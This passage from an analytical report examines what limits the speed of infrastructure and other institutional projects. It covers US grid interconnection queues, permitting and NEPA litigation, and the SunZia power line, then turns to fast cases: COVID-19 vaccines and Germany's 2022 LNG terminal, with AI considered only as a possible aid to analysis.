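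Johnston and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in the costs of the projects that remained in PJM's queue. The length of the queue mattered more, since a project's chance of receiving its final study in a given quarter fell by 12.7 percent when the number of projects ahead of it rose by 10 percent. PJM's official timetable allowed six months for that study, but the median project waited 15 months and a tenth of projects waited more than three years.

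### Berkeley Lab's figures

At the end of 2025, developers were seeking grid connections for 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and storage, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's data. That total had peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts two years earlier. Existing U.S. power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,320 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

Most of the projects in the queue will probably never open. Of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Developers withdraw more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing an agreement.

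The projects that do open have taken longer and longer to do so. The figures below for 2007 to 2024 come from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of Berkeley Lab's report. Those for 2005 and 2025 come from *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026), by the trade group Advanced Energy United. The 2025 figure is consistent with Berkeley Lab's statement that the wait now exceeds five years.

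| Year the plant opened | Median months from request to operation | Median months from agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 | – |
| 2007 | – | 11 |
| 2008 | 22 | – |
| 2015 | 36 | 19 |
| 2024 | 55 | 35 |
| 2025 | 60 | – |

These medians cover only finished projects with known dates. Texas, where connections are relatively fast, accounted for 55 percent of the projects used to calculate the 2024 median time from request to operation, while MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, accounted for none. The national median therefore probably understates the wait in most other regions. The last column is even less reliable, because Rand and colleagues had the necessary dates for only 1,161 of 4,432 operating projects.

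Interconnection.fyi, the company that helps Berkeley Lab collect its data, first reported a median wait of 5.9 years for plants that opened in 2025 (Zhang and Talley, 2026, *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*). Its later newsletter, *Queues Are Healing* (2026), lowered this to 5.5 years, still about half a year more than Berkeley Lab's figure for the same year. The figures probably differ mainly because the two sources have usable dates for different projects.

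The completion rate also depends on whether you count projects or gigawatts. *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a fact sheet from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, counts projects and gives a rate of about 19 percent for requests from 2000 to 2020. The rate by gigawatts is lower because large projects fail more often than small ones.

### What instant studies could save

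PJM publishes enough dates to show how part of the wait was spent. Its *Interconnection study statistics* (2026) covers Transition Cycle 1, the group that included Steward Creek. The cycle began in January 2024 with 306 projects, and 130 remained by the last of three phases. The impact studies averaged 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or 455 days in total. Engineers worked on more detailed studies of the utilities' equipment during the same phases. The cycle took about 700 days from its start to the signing of agreements in December 2025, so roughly 245 days went to developers' decisions, contracts and other steps between studies.

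Steward Creek had waited four years before this cycle began, and PJM had completed an impact study of the project in 2021 under its old rules. The 455 days of new study were only about a fifth of the six years between Steward Creek's request and its agreement.

A rough division for a typical project can start from a total of 60 months. PJM's figures suggest 15 months for study and 8 for decisions and contracts. The other 37 months consist of waiting for other projects and of the work that follows the agreement, but the data give two quite different splits:

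- Plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months from agreement to operation. That leaves only 2 months of waiting for other projects.
- Projects that signed agreements in 2025 had taken well over three years to get there. If that means 38 months, they spent 15 months waiting for other projects, which leaves 22 months after the agreement.

The splits disagree because the medians come from different projects. The stage-speed formula then gives the following results:

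| Part of a 60-month wait | Long final stage | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Study, including computation | 15 months | 15 months |
| Waiting for other projects | 2 months | 15 months |
| Developers' decisions and contracts | 8 months | 8 months |
| Equipment, permits and building | 35 months | 22 months |
| Speed-up if studies were instant | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Speed-up if the waiting disappeared too | 1.40 | 2.00 |

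Instant studies would save 15 months in either case, or up to 30 months if they also cleared the line of projects waiting for engineers. Faster computers alone would save less than 15 months, because the study time includes collecting data, correcting models and getting information from utilities. None of these sources reports the computing time separately.

The savings could also be smaller for projects still waiting for permits, which developers usually seek while in the queue. The data also do not separate equipment deliveries from building, but Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) judge in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* that electrical equipment, construction of upgrades and local permitting are becoming as much of a constraint as the queue. In California, solar farms built since 2018 typically opened more than four years after their agreements were signed. Rand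 and colleagues attribute this largely to permits, unfinished transmission lines, and the time needed to find buyers and equipment.

The formula measures only how long successful projects take, but faster studies could also let more projects succeed. Johnston and colleagues estimated this effect with a model in which developers decide at each stage whether to keep waiting. In the model, delivering PJM's studies 50 percent faster would have cut the average wait in the queue by 20 percent and raised the capacity completing the process by about 30 percent, or 18.4 gigawatts. About a fifth of that gain comes from developers changing their plans because they expect a faster queue.

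In this model, a project completes the process when its developer signs an agreement. Some projects withdraw after that, so the gain in working power plants would be smaller. If two fifths of the extra capacity withdrew, in line with the national record, about 11 gigawatts would be left, which is still a large benefit from doing the same studies sooner.

### Order 2023 and the great clear-out

Applying for a grid connection used to be cheap. The developer of a 20-megawatt project in PJM paid three deposits totaling $72,000, when building a wind or solar farm of that size cost roughly $32 million. Developers could afford to request connections at several sites and wait to see which one was cheapest.

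In July 2023 FERC issued Order 2023 to discourage this. Many grid operators had studied projects one at a time, as applications arrived. The order requires them to study projects in groups, called clusters, and to prioritize those ready to proceed. Developers must control 90 percent of the land they need when they apply and all of it by the time of the detailed study of the connection equipment. They also pay larger deposits, and penalties if they withdraw. Grid operators pay penalties for late studies. A federal appeals court upheld the order in July 2026 (Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw 2026, *Energy Law*).

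Clusters let engineers study many projects at once, but a withdrawal can then disrupt more projects. The penalties and land requirements are supposed to make late withdrawals rarer by keeping weak projects out.

Developers withdrew projects totaling 733 gigawatts in 2025 by Zhang and Talley's count, and more than 750 by Berkeley Lab's. This may not have been a sudden surge. Interconnection.fyi had counted only 296 gigawatts for 2024, but that total left out withdrawals without a recorded date, and the company now thinks the true figure was between 440 and 590. Berkeley Lab counted more than 700 gigawatts for 2024, so by its figures withdrawals hardly rose.

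Order 2023 is one of several possible causes of the withdrawals in 2025. A tax law signed in July 2025 gave solar and wind developers until July 2026 to start construction if they wanted to secure federal tax credits. Developers withdrew 283 gigawatts in the first half of the year, before the law passed, and another 450 in the second half. Large clusters in MISO also reached deadlines that summer for developers to pay more or leave. Berkeley Lab's data show that gas capacity in the queues rose by 86 percent during 2025, while solar, wind and storage each fell by 16 to 19 percent. Order 2023 applies to all of these technologies, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

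Texas offers a partial comparison, because the tax law applies there and Order 2023 does not. Adam Wilson's *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that the state's queue grew from 245 gigawatts in 2023 to 421 in June 2026, while California's fell by half. This suggests that the reforms helped reduce California's queue. But the queues of MISO and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, also grew under Order 2023, and demand from data centres encouraged new projects in Texas.

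PJM's queue shrank the most, from 424 gigawatts to 31, largely because PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022. By August 2026 it had accepted 715 projects totaling more than 200 gigawatts into its next cycle, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026). A queue can therefore shrink because its operator has temporarily stopped reviewing new requests.

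Johnston and colleagues' model is another reason for caution about fees. In the model, a non-refundable entry fee of $20,000 per megawatt would have reduced the capacity completing PJM's process by 0.3 percent and slightly lengthened the average wait. A deposit of the same size, returned on completion, would have raised completed capacity by 0.5 percent. The fees mostly kept out weak projects that would have left early anyway, rather than the stronger projects that caused most of the congestion. But the model uses requests only up to 2020, and queues grew by 20 to 40 percent a year from 2019 to 2023. Fees may help more when a queue holds many more speculative projects.

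### Shorter waits in 2026

Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. Order 2023 probably explains little of this improvement, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The 2026 figure covers only six months, and the company revised its 2025 figure from 5.9 to 5.5 years, a change more than half as large as the improvement.

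Withdrawal times are better evidence that the reforms are working. Projects that left in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025. In May, PJM removed 353 requests dating from 2022 and 2023 because their developers had not reapplied under the new rules. Without those old requests, the median would probably have been even lower. Engineers waste less time on projects when developers give up sooner. However, the tax law may also have persuaded some recent applicants to leave.

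Interconnection studies have not clearly become faster. In June 2026, Advanced Energy United saw no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests more quickly, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*. New York's first cluster study under the order took longer than scheduled. MISO had announced further delays to its 2021, 2022 and 2023 clusters, even though it had automated part of its process. In November, FERC approved rule changes meant to prevent delays to about 125 gigawatts of MISO projects, according to Howland's *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026).

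PJM did better. Campbell and colleagues found that it kept to its timetable for clearing old requests by hiring staff and using new software. It now plans to take one to two years to study each project in its new cycle. If it can do that for 715 projects, the study stage will be much shorter than it was for Steward Creek.

### Connecting first in Texas

Most American grid operators make a new plant pay for any network upgrades it requires, often including those needed to deliver its power when the grid is busy. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, instead uses "connect and manage". It studies the plant's connection but does not require upgrades to the wider network. If a line later becomes congested, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less (curtailment).

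Since 2010, projects in Texas have taken an average of about 23 months to go from request to agreement. Outside Texas, projects that chose a similar service, in which the operator may curtail them, took 35 months and those that wanted firmer access took 36, so accepting curtailment had not by itself sped up the studies. In its fact sheet, the Senate committee blames operators for putting both kinds of project through much the same studies.

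Developers also complete a larger share of their proposed projects in Texas. By the end of 2024, 22 percent of the capacity requested there from 2000 to 2019 was operating, compared with 13 percent nationally and 9 percent in California. The Senate committee reports that Texas added about 43 gigawatts from 2020 to 2024, while PJM, whose grid is twice as large, added 18. The committee published those figures to promote a bill that would spread the Texan approach, and it does not separate the effect of connection rules from other advantages of the Texas market. But Rand and colleagues also consider connect and manage a likely reason for the state's high rate of agreements.

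Texas's 12-month advantage is almost as large as the 15 months that instant studies would save in the rough division above. It comes mainly from leaving out work that other operators consider necessary. In April 2026, ERCOT had no study backlog, despite 453 gigawatts of active requests.

Unlike ERCOT's studies, PJM's check that a plant can deliver its power when the grid is under strain. A plant in Texas may open quickly but then be unable to sell all its power. West Texas has long had severe congestion, and ERCOT has approved more than $30 billion of new high-voltage lines that should help relieve it. Until 2026, electricity customers ultimately paid the full cost of the grid work needed to connect new plants. Developers now pay any cost above a standard allowance. Other regions could adopt ERCOT's connect-and-manage approach without new technology, but their regulators would have to accept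 more curtailment and decide who pays for the lines that eventually reduce it.

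## Permits, lawsuits and local opposition

A grid agreement gives a developer the right to connect a power plant, but not to build it. Steward Creek's developer, for example, still needs its major site permits.

A permit is a public authority's permission to do a particular thing in a particular place, usually with conditions. A county board may decide whether a solar farm suits the surrounding land. The US Army Corps of Engineers decides whether the builder may fill a wetland, and a state utility commission may decide whether a new power line is needed. One authority's approval does not replace another's, so a single refusal can stop a project.

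If a project needs approval from five authorities, and each independently accepts 90 percent of applications, the project has a 59 percent chance of obtaining all five permits. If one authority approved everything, the chance would rise only to 66 percent. Real decisions are not independent, since a project that angers one authority often angers others, but reforming one permit still leaves the rest in place.

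### Environmental review, step by step

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve, fund or build a project. The longest kind of study is an environmental impact statement, whose main milestones appear in the Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines*. The process works as follows:

1. The agency chooses the level of review. Routine actions usually get a categorical exclusion, which requires little study. Other projects get a short environmental assessment, or a full impact statement if the effects may be significant.
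2. For a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks what it should study.
3. It publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including not building it.
4. The public and other agencies comment, and the agency responds in a final statement.
5. The agency announces its choice in a record of decision.
6. Opponents may ask a court to review the decision.

Finishing these steps does not guarantee a permit. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that the review informs the agency's decision, while other laws generally determine whether the agency may grant the permit. NEPA itself does not prevent an agency from approving a harmful project once it has properly studied the project's effects.

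The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the notice of intent to the final statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). That was 28 percent less than in 2020, which implies a median of about 3.1 years then. About 41 percent of the 2024 statements took no more than two years, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). These figures exclude reviews that agencies never finished and any preparation before the notice.

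The R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* gives an older, often quoted figure of 4.5 years. That figure is an average, so a few very long reviews raise it, and it counts time up to the record of decision. Comparing it with 2.2 years would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

The median length of impact statements also fell, from a peak of 490 pages in 2016 to 312 by 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021). In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and set a two-year deadline that agencies can extend. Appendices don't count towards the page limit, so agencies may move material there.

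Only about 1 percent of NEPA reviews are full impact statements, the longest kind, but large power lines and pipelines are among the projects most likely to need them. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. That may be true of federal decisions in general but not of these projects.

### How often opponents sue

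In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined 355 major projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Before construction, opponents sued over 28 percent of the projects that needed a full impact statement, and 89 percent of those disputes included a NEPA claim. The share of projects facing lawsuits was 31 percent for transmission lines, 38 percent for wind farms, 50 percent for pipelines and nearly two thirds for solar farms. The solar figure is weak evidence about farms on private land, many of which need no federal statement.

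Lawsuits look much rarer in government-wide figures. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year and that courts have historically heard 100 to 150 cases annually, or roughly one per thousand actions. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* points out that about 95 percent of reviews are categorical exclusions, which cover things like hiring staff and holding picnics. Bennon and Wilson's rates are therefore the better guide for someone planning a large power line.

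The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 NEPA cases in district and appeals courts. The median project spent 19 months in legal proceedings, and 7 percent spent more than six years. If 28 percent of projects each lost 19 months, the average loss across all projects would be about five months. The few very long cases would raise that average, but builders can often keep working during a lawsuit, which would lower it.

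An earlier study by the same institute, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *NEPA Case Pile-Up Shows Need for Reform*. The study found an average of 4.2 years between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Critics of NEPA often cite this figure as the delay that litigation adds, but it includes time before anyone sued and time when construction may have continued. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* also criticises the study for not showing how many decisions were not challenged.

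Agencies may win so often because many of the lawsuits are weak and serve mainly to delay projects, or because the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies prepare carefully. The R Street Institute found some evidence for the second explanation. Agencies that spent longer on their documents tended to do better in court, while the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service also approves logging, which attracts determined opponents. But it suggests that an agency that speeds up a review by studying less could lose some of the saved time in court.

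### Local bans and contested projects

Most American wind and solar farms also need local approval. In 37 states, local authorities can set standards for where developers may build and for details such as turbine height and noise, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *New Report Shows the Diversity of Clean Energy Siting Policies*.

By the end of 2025, the Sabin Center at Columbia Law School had found at least 888 state and local rules that block renewable energy and 567 projects contested by organised campaigns, across 48 states, according to its *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (2026). These minimum counts of known cases are good evidence that opposition is widespread. They do not show what share of proposed projects meets opposition, because the centre does not count uncontested projects.

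The Sabin Center (2025) gives a better indication of the effect. It reports that developers cancelled at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects during siting between 2018 and 2023, largely because of community opposition, local ordinances and zoning. But developers may have several reasons for cancelling a project, and one that faces local opposition may also have an expensive grid connection.

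Better technology could meet some of these rules. A quieter turbine might comply with a noise limit that rules out today's models, and more efficient panels would need less land. Neither would help in a county that bans all large wind and solar farms.

### Seventeen years for one power line

The SunZia transmission line carries wind power about 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona. Its developer applied to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land on the route, in September 2008. Construction began fifteen years later, in September 2023, and took more than two years.

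| Period | Months | What happened | Main type of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 – May 2009 | 8 | The bureau handled the application and prepared to start its review | Paperwork |
| May 2009 – June 2013 | 49 | The bureau wrote its first impact statement and compared routes | Analysis |
| June 2013 – January 2015 | 19 | The Defense Department objected to a route near White Sands Missile Range, and the parties agreed to bury parts of the line; the Interior Department then approved it | Negotiation |
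| January 2015 – March 2020 | 62 | Arizona's elected utility commissioners approved the line in 2016; New Mexico's rejected the application in 2018 but allowed a new one | Political decision |
| March 2020 – June 2021 | 15 | The developer requested a different route in New Mexico, and the bureau prepared another review | Paperwork |
| June 2021 – May 2023 | 23 | The bureau wrote a second impact statement and approved the new route | Analysis |
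| May – September 2023 | 4 | The developer completed the remaining steps before construction | Paperwork |
| From January 2024 | During construction | Two tribal nations and two conservation groups sued over the San Pedro Valley in Arizona | Litigation |

The labels simplify the history. New Mexico's commissioners made a political decision, but they rejected the application partly because it lacked detail about the line's location. The developer also needed customers for the power during those five years.

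The two periods of analysis lasted 72 months in total, or 40 percent of the fifteen years. If AI had completed both analyses instantly and nothing else had changed, construction could have started after nine years, a speed-up of 1.67 times. Halving the analysis time would have given a speed-up of 1.25 times. Both figures probably overstate what AI could achieve, because the 72 months include public comment and consultation with tribes as well as technical work.

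Lawsuits delayed this line less than its long history might suggest. A federal judge refused to halt construction in April 2024 and later dismissed the case. An appeals court revived it in May 2025, ruling that the plaintiffs had plausibly argued that the government failed to consult properly about the valley's historic importance. By then crews had been building for more than a year and a half. This speed hurt the tribes, because a later win in court could not restore ground that had already been disturbed.

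### The Seven County ruling

Two days after that appeals court decision, the Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court had found it inadequate, partly because it included too little about the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

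All eight justices who took part sided with the regulator. The majority held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects, and told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. Axios' *Environmental permitting review narrowed in wake of Supreme Court decision* (2025) reported that federal agencies began to narrow their review procedures within about a month of the ruling.

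Several appeals courts have followed the ruling closely. One said that "the era of searching NEPA Review is over," according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*. Environmental groups have still won some cases in lower courts, including challenges to logging projects that the Forest Service approved without identifying where the logging would happen. Courts defer to an agency's judgement about its evidence, but this deference protects an agency less when it hasn't done the analysis.

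### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress then went further. The House of Representatives had passed the SPEED Act, which would have limited NEPA lawsuits, in December 2025. A broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), appeared in the Senate on 30 September 2026, and President Trump signed it on 3 December. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes to lawsuits:

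| | Earlier law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | Six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | People whom the decision harms, even if they did not comment | Only people who commented during the review |
| If the review is flawed | A court could cancel the approval | A court can only send the review back for correction |

The lawyer David Bookbinder (2026), who opposed the bill, expected the 150-day limit to matter less than it seems, because opponents already try to sue quickly. The change in the last row matters more. Cancelling an unlawful approval used to be the "ordinary" remedy, according to *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025). Now the approval stays in force while the agency corrects its study.

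The law also makes existing permits harder to revoke and expands federal power to approve certain large transmission lines, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). The expanded power might help a future line like SunZia if one state refuses to approve it. Even environmental groups that fought the bill considered its grid reforms vital, as *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports.

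It is too early to measure any effect because agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. They will also need enough staff to meet the new deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorise and then provide money for those staff. The October version of the bill was harsher. According to Bookbinder, it barred the head of an agency that missed a deadline from travelling more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished the work.

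Congress passed this version of the permitting reform bill in 62 days, but it followed years of lobbying and failed negotiations. Both parties split in the House, where 46 Democrats voted for the bill and 165 against, while 11 Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). AI could have drafted the text in minutes, but the bill's sponsors still had to find a compromise that fossil fuel companies, renewable energy developers and enough legislators would accept.

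### Faster wind permits in Germany

Germany has recently made it easier to get permits for renewable energy. A 2022 law declared renewable energy to be in the "overriding public interest", which gives it extra weight when officials compare it with other interests, such as protecting a view or a historic building. Another law required the German states to set aside 2 percent of the country's land for wind power by 2032. From 2023, under emergency European Union rules, wind projects in many designated areas no longer needed a separate environmental impact assessment.

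Approvals then rose quickly, according to figures from the German wind industry:

| Year | Onshore wind capacity approved | New capacity installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 4 gigawatts | 2.4 gigawatts |
| 2023 | About 8 gigawatts | 3.6 gigawatts |
| 2024 | About 14 gigawatts | 3.3 gigawatts |

Approved capacity more than tripled in two years, while yearly installations rose by less than 40 percent. Much of the difference is a time lag, because after approval developers still have to win a subsidy auction, order turbines and build. The permitting reforms also do not explain all of the rise in approvals, because Germany raised the maximum price in its wind auctions by about a quarter for 2023, which gave developers another reason to apply.

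The German and American reforms remove different obstacles. Germany changed the decisions themselves by setting aside land and telling officials how to weigh competing interests. The American law's new limits on lawsuits mainly protect decisions that agencies have already made, so they do little for a solar farm that a county has refused.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Supporters of faster approval see uncertainty as a problem as well as delay. Developers cannot predict whether someone will sue or whether a court will halt the work, so lenders charge more and some projects never begin, according to the Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*. Delay can also harm the environment the review is supposed to protect, because old coal and gas plants keep running while a wind farm awaits approval.

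Defenders of the safeguards reply that a review means little if nobody can enforce it. Bookbinder argues that agencies will put minimal effort into their studies once a bad study no longer endangers the project. Wind developers wanted the rules that protect permits because a hostile administration could otherwise cancel a project halfway through, but Bookbinder reads those rules as also preventing a future government from tightening a permit after discovering unexpected harm.

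Both sides are right about some delays. A delay is worthwhile if the expected benefit of changing the decision or improving its terms exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose each month of delay costs a project $10 million, so a six-month study costs $60 million. If the study has a 5 percent chance of preventing $2 billion of damage, its expected benefit is $100 million and the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected benefit is only $20 million and the delay is not worthwhile. If faster analysis shortened the same study to one month, it would cost $10 million and be worth doing in both cases.

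Some delay adds nothing to a decision, as when a file sits unread on an official's desk for six months. Other time that looks empty to a developer is useful to opponents, and Bookbinder notes that a long review gives them a chance to organise and inform the public. AI could help them read the documents faster, but residents would still need time to meet and decide what they want. Objections to SunZia did change the project. The later route avoided the military's test area, and the developer no longer had to bury parts of the line there.

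AI can help most where a delay comes from missing information. It could compare more routes, predict effects on wildlife and find gaps in an application before officials do. This might have prevented New Mexico's rejection of SunZia in 2018. Field surveys would still take time, because biologists have to wait for the nesting season to see where birds nest.

Other delays come from conflicting interests. The tribes that sued over SunZia value the San Pedro Valley for its history and culture, and no measurement can determine how much of that value the country should give up for cleaner electricity. NEPA lawsuits can hide this kind of conflict because the law makes opponents argue that a study is incomplete, even when they object to the project itself. A better study may therefore defeat their case without changing their minds.

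New technology can sometimes reduce local opposition. Burying a high-voltage line usually costs several times as much as hanging it from towers, so developers rarely offer to do it. If faster research made underground cables nearly as cheap as overhead lines, residents who object to the view would have less reason to fight a project, though cheaper cables would not address objections to digging through a burial site.

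## Cases in which institutions moved fast

Institutions have occasionally done in months what normally takes them years. If better research made that possible, superhuman research speed could make it more common. Three recent cases help test this: COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, Germany's first terminal for liquefied gas in 2022, and the private power stations that AI companies built in 2025 and 2026.

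### A vaccine designed in days

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health took about eleven months to go from a design to an authorised COVID-19 vaccine.

Their vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. After an injection, the body's own cells make the virus's spike protein, which prepares the immune system to recognise the virus. Designing the vaccine mainly meant choosing the right genetic sequence. The team settled on one in mid-January 2020, as *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports, only days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* and *SARS-CoV-2*, two medical reviews, give the dates of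 the trials that followed:

| Step | Date | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January 2020 | 0 |
| Phase 1 trial begins (safety, in a small group) | 16 March | 63 |
| Phase 2 trial begins (dose, in hundreds of people) | May | About 135 |
| Phase 3 trial begins (protection, in 30,000 people) | 27 July | 196 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 340 |

An instant design would have brought authorisation forward by a few days, or about 1 percent of the total.

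The phase 3 trial took far longer than the design, and better analysis could not have shortened it much. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and regulators wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. The dosing and follow-up would have taken about three months even if every volunteer had joined on the first day.

The trial also had to wait for people to catch the disease. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. By the main analysis, 11 people in the first group and 185 in the second had fallen ill, which gives

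efficacy = 1 − 11/185 ≈ 94 percent

With fewer infections in the population, the same result would have taken longer. An AI-designed drug would face similar waits.

### Overlapping trials and early manufacturing

Vaccine companies usually finish one phase of clinical trials and study the data before they start the next, and they put off most manufacturing until they know that the vaccine works. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to shorten this process, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the companies did it.

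Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 began phase 3 before completing phase 1. Each first checked early safety and antibody results from a small group, but did not wait for the long follow-up to end. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data, but this time it took three weeks. That saved far more time than a faster design could have. Companies also ran some animal studies alongside the human trials, or relied on earlier studies of similar vaccines.

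Large-scale vaccine manufacturing began during the trials, and the government bore much of the financial risk by paying for production and ordering doses in advance. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. To see why this can be worthwhile, suppose the first batch costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of failing. Early production then wastes $500 million on average. Since the benefit also comes only half the time, early production is worthwhile if getting a working vaccine three months sooner is worth more than $1 billion. A company might not earn that much from an earlier launch, but a country in a pandemic gains far more than the company does.

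Speed had some drawbacks. One company did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and it recognised that its dose might be higher than necessary. At a higher dose, the same amount of material makes fewer injections.

Production then became the constraint. Americans received their first shots on 14 December, but by the end of January companies had released only 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. GAO found that some supplies that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. The government gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts and sped up visas for foreign technicians.

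The rest of the world waited longer for Covid-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, nearly two years after the design, about 58 percent of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but the share was below 10 percent in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data. Richer countries had bought most of the early supply.

### The research that came first

The design took days because researchers had already done years of work. They had tested mRNA vaccines against influenza and Zika in animals, as *COVID-19 Vaccines Currently under Preclinical and Clinical Studies* describes, although no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine for people. They had also learned from work on related coronaviruses how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell.

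Operation Warp Speed gives some idea of how much this mattered, because it supported six vaccines during the same emergency. By the end of January 2021, both mRNA vaccines had US authorisation. Three others were in phase 3, and the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, which used an older protein-based method, had not yet reached that stage. Six vaccines are too few for a firm conclusion, and the companies differed in experience and in how much help they received. But urgency alone does not explain why the mRNA vaccines came first.

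Faster research during 2020 would therefore have saved little time, but faster research during the 2010s might have saved much more. AI could do such work for other diseases by preparing and testing vaccines against many families of viruses before any of them causes a pandemic.

### Ten months to a German gas terminal

Germany used existing technology to replace part of its Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Other countries already sold liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Germany had no LNG terminal, so it chartered an existing floating one, the *Höegh Esperanza*, a ship that warms the liquid back into gas. Germany still needed a jetty at the port of Wilhelmshaven and a 26-kilometre pipeline to the gas grid.

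The companies behind Germany's first LNG terminal, in Wilhelmshaven, began preparing permit applications in March, drove the first pile on 5 May and opened the terminal on 17 December, according to *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), a press release from the pipeline's builder, OGE, and its partners. Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* gives a construction time of 194 days, which matches the period from the first pile to the jetty's inauguration in November.

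An emergency law of 24 May, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), or LNG Acceleration Act, declared these projects urgently necessary and relaxed the rules for approving them. Holznagel, in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, compares some of its deadlines with the usual ones:

| Step | Usual rule | Emergency rule for floating terminals |
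|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment | Required for projects covered by the general law | None, if faster approval would help to prevent or manage a gas crisis |
| Public display of the plans | Four weeks | One week |
| Further time for objections | Two weeks | One week |
| Public hearing | Required | Optional |
| Early start on construction | After a complete application | Before the application is complete or the public has commented, if approval is likely |
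| Plans to compensate for damage to nature | Settled with the approval | Up to two years later |

The shorter display and objection periods saved only four weeks. Skipping the environmental assessment probably saved more, because such assessments can require months of fieldwork. The law was not the only reason for the speed, since builders drove the first pile 19 days before the law was signed. The port authority and the energy company Uniper had already studied the site's feasibility. About 1,000 people worked on the project, and the applications ran to more than 3,500 pages. AI could have helped write and check the applications, but it could not have done physical work such as driving the piles.

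The terminal was expensive for taxpayers. The European Commission approved about €4.06 billion of German state aid to operate four floating terminals, including this one, according to LNG Industry's *Commission approves €4.06 billion German State aid measure*. The ship also adds chlorine to seawater to keep its pipes clear, then discharges the water near the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe argues in *LNG-Standort Wilhelmshaven* that this harms marine life.

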